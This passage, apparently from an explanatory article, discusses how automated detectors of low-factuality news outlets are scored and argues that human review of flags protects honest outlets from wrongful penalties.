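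The contest's error measure doesn't settle the question either, because it penalises rating a low-factuality outlet "high" exactly as much as rating a high-factuality outlet "low". Few users would consider those mistakes equally bad.

The response to a flag matters as much as the threshold for flagging. Tran and colleagues suggest that a news aggregator or social network could show a credibility warning, which readers can ignore, or disable the share buttons. The detector that was right in only 25% of its flags becomes quite useful if a person reviews them first. The reviewer reads 65 outlets instead of 1,000, finds 16 of the 20 bad ones, and clears the 49 honest ones before they are harmed. NewsGuard asks publishers for comment before it publishes a rating. An automatic system that acts on its own flags gives the 49 honest outlets no chance to respond, and some of them may not find out why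 their traffic fell.
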